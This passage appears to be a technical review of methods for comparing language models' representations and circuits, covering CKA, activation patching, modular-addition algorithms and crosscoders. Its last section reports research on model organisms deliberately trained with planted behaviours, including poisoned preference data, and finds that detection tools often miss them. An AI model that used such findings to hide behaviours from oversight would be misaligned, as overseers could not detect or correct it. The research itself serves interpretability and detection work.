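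With 1,000 inputs and activation vectors of length 4,096, one can nearly always find a linear map that turns one model's activations into another's exactly, even if the activations are unrelated. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that convergence can become almost trivial on a finite sample if the allowed maps are too flexible. Anyone who fits such a map should test it on inputs not used to fit it.

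### Close predictions, different representations

Equal outputs limit how much two models' representations can differ at the last layer. A language model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. It takes the inner product of each token's vector with the final representation of the context, and converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Suppose two models' final representations have the same number of dimensions, and one of the models uses every dimension. If the models give exactly the same probabilities in every context, an invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. This requires a vocabulary larger than the number of dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and about a thousand dimensions.

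Nielsen and colleagues prove that this conclusion can fail when the probabilities are nearly but not exactly equal. Two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have final representations that are far from linearly related.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, where each token has an arrow of the same length pointing in a different direction. Each context's representation points closest to the arrow of its most likely next token. They make the second model by shuffling the arrows among the tokens and moving each context's representation with the arrow of its most likely next token, keeping the angle between them the same. If the arrow for "cat" was next to the one for "dog" in the first model, it may be next to the one for "chair" in the second. With a suitable shuffle, no linear map relates the two sets of representations.

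Now lengthen all the arrows. Both models become more certain of the same token in every context, and they disagree only about how to divide the shrinking remainder. The KL divergence goes to zero while the representations stay where they were. In the simulation below, the mean canonical correlation would be 1 if the representations were linearly related:

| Length of token vectors | KL divergence in nats | Mean canonical correlation |
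|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The theorem proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training produces them. It also depends on near-certain predictions, whereas a model with a loss of 2.95 nats makes uncertain predictions for most tokens. But even such a model gives almost no probability to most of its vocabulary, and large differences in logits there barely affect the KL divergence. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9 nats, but this adds only about 0.000006 nats to the KL divergence.

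Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one model, the representations of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, while in a second training run they lay between those of automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. This is a good example of models with similar losses but different representations. It doesn't illustrate the theorem, though, because the models' predictions also differed a great deal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. In another experiment, on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar predictions and representations, so size may reduce the problem.

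In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace KL divergence by a distance that counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. After shifting each model's logits so that they average zero in every context, they define d² as the average over contexts of the summed squared differences between the two models' logits. They prove that

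mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

where m is the length of the representations and μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. A small enough d therefore does guarantee similar representations.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small d only if no token's probability is too low. If every probability is at least τ, d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 nats would then guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful in practice.

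They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds. The teacher had learned to encode a visual attribute, such as the colour of the crest, so that a linear probe could read it. All the students classified the birds about as well as the teacher:

| Network | Bird class | Attribute, read by a probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
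| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 3% accuracy. You could not tell from the class accuracies alone that the first student had lost the attribute. However, the students trained on logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from better imitation overall. These are small classifiers with representations of length ten, and the researchers have not yet repeated the experiment with language models. Liu and colleagues' lookup table is a more extreme case from language modelling, with the best possible loss but the worst probe accuracy.

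### Do representations converge?

Representations are often surprisingly similar, given how much they can differ in theory. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they are trained on different data, for different purposes, or on images rather than text. They gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models. The better the language model, the more closely each caption's nearest neighbours in that model matched the corresponding image's nearest neighbours in a vision model.

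Some of the evidence came from measures that give large models inflated scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with the length of the vectors even when the activations are unrelated. If both models' activations are random noise, with n inputs and vectors of length d, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and vectors of length 4,096, two models that have nothing in common would score about 0.8. Real activations are less spread out than noise, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes wider models look more alike. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

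Another problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of images and captions, repeat the whole analysis many times, and take a high percentile of the results as a threshold t. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an original score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

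They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the second half of this conclusion is premature because taking the maximum over layers can itself make the corrected trend disappear. For Meta's first LLaMA models, the correction turned a size trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

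They also re-examine a finding that nearest-neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so overlap on the larger set depends on much finer distinctions. With some choices of features, the overlap stayed almost stable when k, the number of neighbours, grew in proportion to the number of inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare, not just in scale.

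Other researchers disagree about how to interpret the evidence overall. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges no consensus on what the models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Shuffling the inputs would not reveal this, because two untrained networks given the same words still have related activations. A comparison of trained models therefore needs an untrained pair as a second baseline.

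### Comparing predictions instead of activations

Picozzi avoids the problem of invertible maps by measuring distances between a model's outputs. If a model gives next-token probabilities p after one context and q after another, the Fisher–Rao distance between the contexts is

2 arccos(Σ √(p_i · q_i)),

where the sum runs over the model's vocabulary. It is zero for identical predictions and largest when no token is possible after both contexts. Each model yields a table of distances between all pairs of contexts. The rank correlation between two such tables shows whether the models order the pairs in the same way from near to far. The models need not have the same vocabulary, because each distance involves only one model.

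Picozzi compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including Transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks. Mean rank agreement was 0.88 for distances between outputs, but 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last layer. To check whether the tokenizers had distorted the result, he converted the predictions into next-byte probabilities. Agreement between models with different tokenizers was then 0.91.

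An agreement of 0.88 doesn't mean the models make nearly the same predictions. For pairs with the same tokenizer, he compared the two models' predictions in the same context, using the straight-line distance between the square roots of their probabilities. The median distance was between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the pair. If only two tokens were possible and one model gave the first 90%, a distance of 0.30 would mean the other model gave it 66%, and a distance of 0.71 would mean 25%. Yet the rank agreement for these pairs was between 0.76 and 0.83. Two models can agree that "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" are similar contexts and still disagree about which word comes next in each.

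Picozzi trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages with the same token frequencies and entropy. At matched predictive accuracy, the distances between outputs depended almost entirely on which language a network had learned rather than on its architecture. Any networks that predict the languages well should show this pattern, so it provides little evidence of how they make their predictions. The work is a single-author preprint that other groups have not yet checked.

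### What to expect from two tied models

None of these experiments compared language models of different sizes at equal loss, so their relevance is indirect. If representations converge as models improve, two models with equal loss should resemble each other more when that loss is low. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab report a similar trend in the outputs of variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed, data order or choice of data. The variants' output distributions differed but became more similar during training.

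The models in the earlier example are 1.60 nats above the lowest possible loss, so no theorem about nearly equal predictions applies to them. I expect them to match fairly well in which contexts they treat as similar and less well in their activations, as Picozzi's models did. A CKA of 0.6 between them would be hard to interpret without the CKA between two training runs of one model with different seeds. Even if those runs scored 0.9, a change of coordinates could explain the lower score.

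Probes are more useful here because one can choose a property that separates two strategies. In Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan task, for example, one could train a linear probe on each model's activations to predict the current intersection. If the probe worked for only one model, that would suggest a difference in what the models represent, provided the probe had enough data and a nonlinear probe also failed on the other model. If it worked for both, either model might still not use that information to predict the next turn.

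Picozzi also found that a linear probe trained on one model to sort contexts into eight semantic categories reached 66% accuracy on another model, compared with 72% on the first and 12.5% for guessing. Models therefore seem to share much of this broad semantic structure. They may still differ in rare skills, which an average similarity score can hide just as an average loss can.

### Geometric summaries and performance

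Some researchers summarize each model's geometry by a single number instead of comparing two models input by input. One such number is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which contains the vectors for all the tokens. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are these amounts. If p_i is the ith singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then

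effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of their total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, because the matrix acts almost entirely along one direction.

Earlier work on Pythia models had linked a low effective rank to poor performance. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues tested this link on 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate. The best models often had a high effective rank, but models with almost the same loss could differ widely in effective rank. It ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among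 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5.

The training settings explain much of this variation. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank but did not always improve performance. Weaker weight decay lowered the effective rank. Two other summaries of the token vectors, their average cosine similarity and how evenly they cover the available directions, did not reliably predict performance either. Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on other kinds of text better than effective rank did.

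Effective rank did reveal one practical difference between models. Some of the 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay had a good loss despite a very low effective rank, but they became much worse after quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits. A large difference in effective rank between two tied models is thus a reason to test quantized versions of both, but not evidence that one has learned more.

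### How tightly data constrain a component

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. Start at the trained weights and consider all nearby settings that raise the loss by less than ε. Then halve ε and see how much the volume of these settings shrinks. In the limit of small ε, the coefficient is

λ = −log₂(volume for ε/2 ÷ volume for ε).

Suppose changing a single weight by w raises the loss by w². The allowed range runs from −√ε to √ε, so halving ε multiplies its width by 0.71, and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, λ is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect, λ is 0. If the loss rises by 100w², λ is still 1/2, although the minimum is much less flat by the measure Liu and colleagues used. Rescaling a weight therefore doesn't affect λ, but it can change both flatness and CKA.

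In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) refine the measure by varying only one component's weights and, optionally, calculating the loss on a chosen kind of text. The result measures how tightly that text constrains that component. They can't compute the volumes in practice, so they randomly sample weights near the trained values, favoring those with low loss, and estimate λ from the average rise in loss.

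They studied small Transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move different information between positions. Heads with low coefficients tended to carry out simple procedures, such as matching brackets, while those with high coefficients had memorized many common sequences of tokens.

Two heads in the second layer were induction heads, which help to predict B after A if "A B" occurred earlier in the text. Their coefficients were nearly identical on the general training text, but one was clearly higher on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, the affected patterns involved more punctuation and special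 characters, as predicted.

The same approach could help compare two tied models by showing whether code constrains corresponding parts to different degrees. But Wang and colleagues compared heads within one model, using the same estimator settings for each. They warn that the method assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify, and that nobody knows the true coefficients for Transformers. They trust the order of the estimates more than their size. Even the order may be unreliable between models of different widths, so an unusual coefficient is best used to choose which component to disable first.

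## Comparing the computations inside the models

To find out whether two models take the same steps, researchers change something inside each model and see how its output responds, because comparing activations can't settle the question. The best place to start is toy networks small enough to describe almost completely. Even with these, researchers disagree about whether two networks compute their answers in the same way.

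### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Hours work the same way with 12 in place of 59, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Many of the trained networks placed the numbers on a circle. If there are p numbers, the number a sits at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

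where the whole number k sets the distance between neighbours. On an ordinary clock face k is 1 and w is 30°.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, since

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

and a similar formula gives the sine. For 10 and 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Each possible answer c then gets the logit

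cos w(a + b − c).

The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two points instead. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the answer. For some other pairs it lies on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle gives the right direction in both cases. A network can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The logit becomes

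|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the pizza algorithm separates the right answer from its neighbours more clearly for some sums than for others:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock: right answer | Clock: next best | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
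| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer gets the same logit. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. For two numbers that are 10 apart, the extra factor is only 0.03 on a circle with k = 3, but 0.93 on a circle with k = 17.

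One network that Zhong and colleagues examined used both of these circles and a third. When they kept only the two strongest directions of its number vectors, which form one circle, it got 33% of sums right. When they kept six directions, which form three circles, it got 91% right.

### Measurements that separate the two algorithms

That network had constant attention, so it could not adjust how much weight it gave each input. Zhong and colleagues compared it with a network that had ordinary attention. Both solved the task, so the researchers could not distinguish them by accuracy and devised two other measurements.

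Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's logit responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. The pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint, so both gradients are the same and the similarity is 1. For the clock algorithm on one circle, the similarity is cos w(a − b), which is −0.87 for 10 and 3 and averages 0 over all pairs.

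To calculate distance irrelevance, one groups the sums by the difference a − b, averages the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits within each group, and divides by their standard deviation over all sums. In the pizza algorithm, the difference determines the correct answer's logit, so the logit doesn't vary within a group and the result is 0. In a clock network, the difference should explain little of the variation, so the result should be closer to 1.

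| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The first network fits the pizza algorithm closely. When the researchers isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The second network is nearer to the clock algorithm, but its gradient symmetricity is 0.33, while an exact clock would have 0.

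Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with a larger share of ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, and those with a smaller share learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. Near the boundary, two networks with the same training data and perfect accuracy could use different algorithms just because one is wider.

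Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers had circular number vectors, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the others added.

### Two algorithms or one?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They argue that both kinds of network use the pizza representation and that the clock does not arise in practice.

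Their argument concerns the first layer of neurons after the attention step. The input to such a neuron is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the network learns. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the whole group of neurons depends only on the sum of the two number vectors, which is twice the midpoint. Plotted together, the group's activations then form a filled disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons keep the two numbers separate and the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the single circle of the clock algorithm.

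Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found a disc in both. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. In hundreds of other networks, φ and ψ were usually close to each other with either kind of attention. A network learned the torus when it received the two number vectors side by side, instead of added together or passed through attention.

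This is strong evidence about the first layer, but some differences between the networks remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed the two older measurements. Neither always separated the two kinds of attention, but they label the gap in gradient symmetricity "very strong" in their table. They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention have an additional term that depends directly on a + b, as the clock algorithm would require. The network with ordinary attention may therefore mostly use the pizza algorithm, with a small clock component.

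*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, describes the pizza and clock networks at a higher level. A group of neurons with k = 15 responds to about every fourth number, because 59/15 is 3.93, so it gives roughly the remainder after division by four. Other groups give other approximate remainders, and together the groups leave only one possible answer. By this description, both networks run the same algorithm, despite what the paper calls their "low level differences".

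So the two networks are the same in how they combine partial answers, but at least slightly different in how attention contributes to each of them. Researchers comparing two tied models have to choose the level of description first, or they can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the models use the same method.

### Activation patching

Nobody can write down formulas like these for a whole language model. Researchers instead look for the components that matter for one narrow task, usually by activation patching. A common task uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Patching also needs a second sentence that is nearly identical but has the opposite answer, here "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The steps are:

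1. Run the model on the first sentence and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on the second sentence and store the activations of every component.
3. Run it on the first sentence again, but replace one component's activations with the stored ones. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. See how far the logit difference has moved towards its value on the second sentence.

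Suppose the difference is +3 on the first sentence and −3 on the second. If replacing the output of one attention head lowers the difference from +3 to +1.5, that head accounts for a quarter of the effect. Both sentences contain the same two names and the same shop, so the head's contribution must concern which name appears twice. Setting the head's output to zero would be less informative, because it would also remove everything else the head does.

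Path patching is a narrower version of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. If attention head A affects the answer only through head B, changing the connection from A to B has the same effect as changing A's whole output.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on this sentence but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a second sentence that uses different names. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. Unlike a successful linear probe, this test shows that the model uses what the researchers found.

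### Comparing one model's circuit with another's

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. Besides the task with two names, they studied whether models choose a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, and an end year for a war that is later than its start year.

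Patching every connection one at a time would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate the effects. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Circuits from models of different sizes can't be compared by matching heads by position, because the sixth head in layer 4 of one model doesn't correspond to the sixth head in layer 4 of another. Tigges and colleagues therefore classified heads by what they do. One kind is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Researchers can detect one by giving the model a random sequence twice and checking whether the head attends to the right place in the first copy.

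In the task with two names, they found three steps in the 160-million-parameter model:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. A second group of heads, called S-inhibition heads, passes on which name is repeated and where it is.
3. Name-mover heads use this to attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

The researchers then used path patching to measure how much each step depended on these heads, as a share of the effect of all heads that could influence it. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly stable over training and were also high in the larger models.

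Individual heads did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head took over from the main head for predicting the next item in a series. Performance hardly changed in either case. Someone comparing only the positions of the heads would have concluded that the model had changed its method.

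The models also differed. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names more directly, while the smallest model that learned the task did not. Copy-suppression heads helped Pythia models choose the right name, although they had lowered performance in the model where researchers first described this circuit. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

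These results give some support to the idea that tied models work alike, since all but the smallest model ended with similar scores on each task. But Tigges and colleagues did not match the models on loss, and they chose tasks that small models can learn. They caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The models also came from one family and were trained on the same text, so the study can't show whether tied models trained on different text work alike.

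### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even within a single model, the data may not determine a unique circuit. Suppose three heads contribute 60%, 20% and 20% of a model's performance on a task, and a circuit counts as faithful if it accounts for at least 80%. Heads 1 and 2 then form a faithful circuit, and so do heads 1 and 3. Two searches of the same model could therefore return circuits that share only one of the three heads. Small random changes between checkpoints can make a search switch from one circuit to the other.

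Redundancy causes a related problem. Imagine two heads that each give the right answer, and a later layer that needs to hear from only one of them. Patching either head alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. One can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the corrupted sentence and restoring one head's original activations:

| How the later layer uses the two heads | Effect lost when one head is corrupted | Effect restored when one head is repaired |
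|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Both heads are needed | 100% | 0% |

Corrupting one head at a time misses heads that can replace each other, while repairing one at a time misses heads that must work together. A larger model may have more spare heads, so patching in only one direction could make it look as if it used a different method from a smaller model when it only has a backup. Researchers should patch both models in both directions and also patch groups of heads together.

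It helps to repeat the circuit search with different example sentences and for several training seeds of each model. If the circuits from two searches of the same model overlap no more than circuits from different models, the overlap can't show whether the models differ. A circuit may still be missing relevant parts, and Tigges and colleagues note that nobody has a definitive way to check for this.

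The same components can also support more than one explanation. Zhong et al. and Moisescu-Pareja et al. analysed the same trained weights and disagreed about the algorithm. An explanation is more convincing if it predicts the results of an intervention that wasn't used to develop it. For example, the pizza formula correctly predicted which sums a network would get wrong when only one circle was left.

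### Repeated text and damaged copying

Large differences in mechanism can affect the loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) suggests that one-layer Transformers follow a different scaling law from deeper ones because one-layer models have no induction heads. Other differences barely affect the loss, and the clearest example is from repeated training text.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text was unique, but a small part was repeated many times. They expressed the damage from this repetition as a reduction in effective size, which is the size of a model that performs equally well when trained only on unique text.

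Repeating data did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. In one case, 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times and so took up 10% of the training tokens. An 800-million-parameter model trained this way had a loss nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model.

Hernandez and colleagues offer a rough calculation to explain why training can lead to such a poor result. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats, and one half that size has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its text perfectly, but predicts the rest only as well as the smaller model. Its average training loss is then

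0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better than 2.0. If the repeated text is too long, the model can't memorize it. If it is very short, memorizing it takes up little capacity. The damage peaks in between.

Repeated training data harmed the models' ability to copy text much more than it harmed their average loss. The researchers tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row and computing the loss. When repeated data made up only 3% of the training tokens, the most harmful number of repeats in training reduced the models' effective size by a factor of at most 1.15 on ordinary test text, but by up to 3 on the copying test.

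By these factors, a damaged model with 800 million parameters would have the same loss as an undamaged model with about 700 million, but it would do only as well on the copying test as an undamaged model with about 270 million. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to comparing mechanisms at equal loss. None of them trains realistic language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, matches their validation loss, and then compares their circuits.

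The damage was easy to see on single tokens in very small models. After the name "Potters" had appeared several times, the probability that a one-layer model gave to the rest of the name after "Pot" fell from above 97% to below 4%. In a two-layer model, the probability of "ley" in the invented word "unDursleyish" fell from 68% to 0.4%. The word appears only once in the passage, so the model has to copy part of it from a similar word.

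Damage to induction heads is the obvious possible explanation for the worse copying. With 3% repeated text, scores on the standard test for these heads fell more than expected from the loss, as if the model were about 1.5 to 2 times smaller. With more repeated text, this extra damage did not always appear, even where copying was still much worse than expected from the loss. When the researchers examined a two-layer model, they could not tell whether its induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it. The experiments show that repetition damages copying, but they don't fully establish how.

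A more recent result shows why researchers should test copying directly instead of counting induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a special copying component. On random sequences of 128 tokens whose second half repeats the first, these models had 4 induction heads in their ordinary layers, while standard models had 13 to 15. The models with the copying component still copied better, and the standard models got worse as the distance between the two copies grew.

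Qin and colleagues found that benchmark results followed a single curve against loss, even when the training text was repeated. But they repeated a whole corpus a few times, and their benchmarks didn't measure copying separately. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small part of the text far more often. Someone comparing two tied models should therefore check how often the most repeated documents appeared in each training set, since the average number of passes can hide this.

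### Crosscoders

Patching starts from a chosen task. A crosscoder can be used to look for differences without choosing a task first. It is a kind of dictionary that describes two models' activations in terms of the same list of features, such as "the user is asking for a summary". For each piece of text x, it computes a strength f_j(x) for every feature j, and most of these strengths are zero. Each feature has one vector for model A and another for model B. The crosscoder uses them to rebuild both models' activations:

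activations of A ≈ constant + Σ f_j(x) · a_j,

activations of B ≈ constant + Σ f_j(x) · b_j.

In the original version, training minimizes the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty:

λ Σ f_j(x) · (length of a_j + length of b_j).

The penalty keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets how strong it is. Researchers then compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors:

score = ½ · (1 + (length of b_j − length of a_j) / larger of the two lengths).

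If both vectors have length 2, the score is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If a_j has length 0, the score is 1 and the feature looks specific to B. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts features scoring 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, above 0.9 as specific to the second model, and below 0.1 as specific to the first. It also shows two ways the penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

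One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when it is active, and contributes a vector of length 1 to model A and one of length 3 to model B. With λ = 2, the best length u for a vector whose true length is ℓ minimizes (ℓ − u)² + 2u. The solution is ℓ − 1, or zero if ℓ is below 1. The crosscoder therefore assigns the feature length 2 in model B and length 0 in model A, so the dictionary no longer shows that model A has it. The resulting score is 1, while the true lengths would have given 0.83.

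The other is decoupling. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 2 to each model. The crosscoder can represent it correctly as one shared feature, with a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. It can also use two features that are always active together, one with a vector only for A and one with a vector only for B. The penalty is still 4, so nothing in training favours the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty on length with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features by keeping only the strongest ones in each batch of text. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes small contributions to zero. One shared feature also counts less toward the limit than two separate ones, which discourages decoupling.

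To check the results, they took each feature that seemed specific to one model and found the multiple of its vector that best explained the other model's activations. The feature is specific to one model if this multiple is near zero, and shared if the multiple is about the same for both models.

They tried both versions on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed the check. Most of the features that BatchTopK labelled as specific passed it, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of harmful request.

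Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Over the first nine tokens measured in each response, the higher-scoring half of the selected BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half by 6%. With the original crosscoder, higher-scoring features did no better than lower-scoring ones.

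All the features together reduced the divergence by only 59% over full responses. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more on its own. A crosscoder may therefore miss a real difference between two models, even after the repair.

The experiments compared models with fine-tuned versions of themselves. Comparing two tied models of different sizes would be harder. The formulas allow a_j and b_j to have different numbers of entries, but if one model's activations have twice the norm overall, every equally important feature gets a score of 0.75, so the activations need rescaling first. The behavioural test is a bigger problem because it relies on the base model's activations still working in the chat model. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates and often different widths, so researchers would have to test each feature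 inside its own model instead.

Two models can also share a feature but compute it differently. Both could have a feature for "this number is even" when one looks up the number and the other checks its last digit. The crosscoder shows which features are present at one layer, but researchers still need patching to find out how each model computed them.

### The same behaviour, but harder to find

If a tool detects something in one model and not in another, the second model may still represent it in a way the tool doesn't detect. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour. They trained 61 from two base models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in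 conversations about the military.

The researchers used seven training methods. The first three trained models on example conversations, on documents that mentioned the behaviour indirectly, or on pairs of better and worse answers. The next three were the same but with unrelated text mixed in. For the seventh, the researchers built the behaviour into the preference data that the base model's developers had used. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points.

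They then applied four tools for detecting the behaviour from activations, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Results varied greatly between training methods, and the best method for one behaviour was often not the best for another. Behaviours built into the original preference data were usually among the hardest to find. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, at least for the cake facts, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the variation.

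Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models to imitate the answers of the first ones, always starting from the other base model. The activation oracles identified the behaviour 16% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41% in the models trained directly, even though both groups showed it about equally often. When the original model had learned from pairs of answers, the oracles identified the behaviour in its imitators less than 6% of the time.

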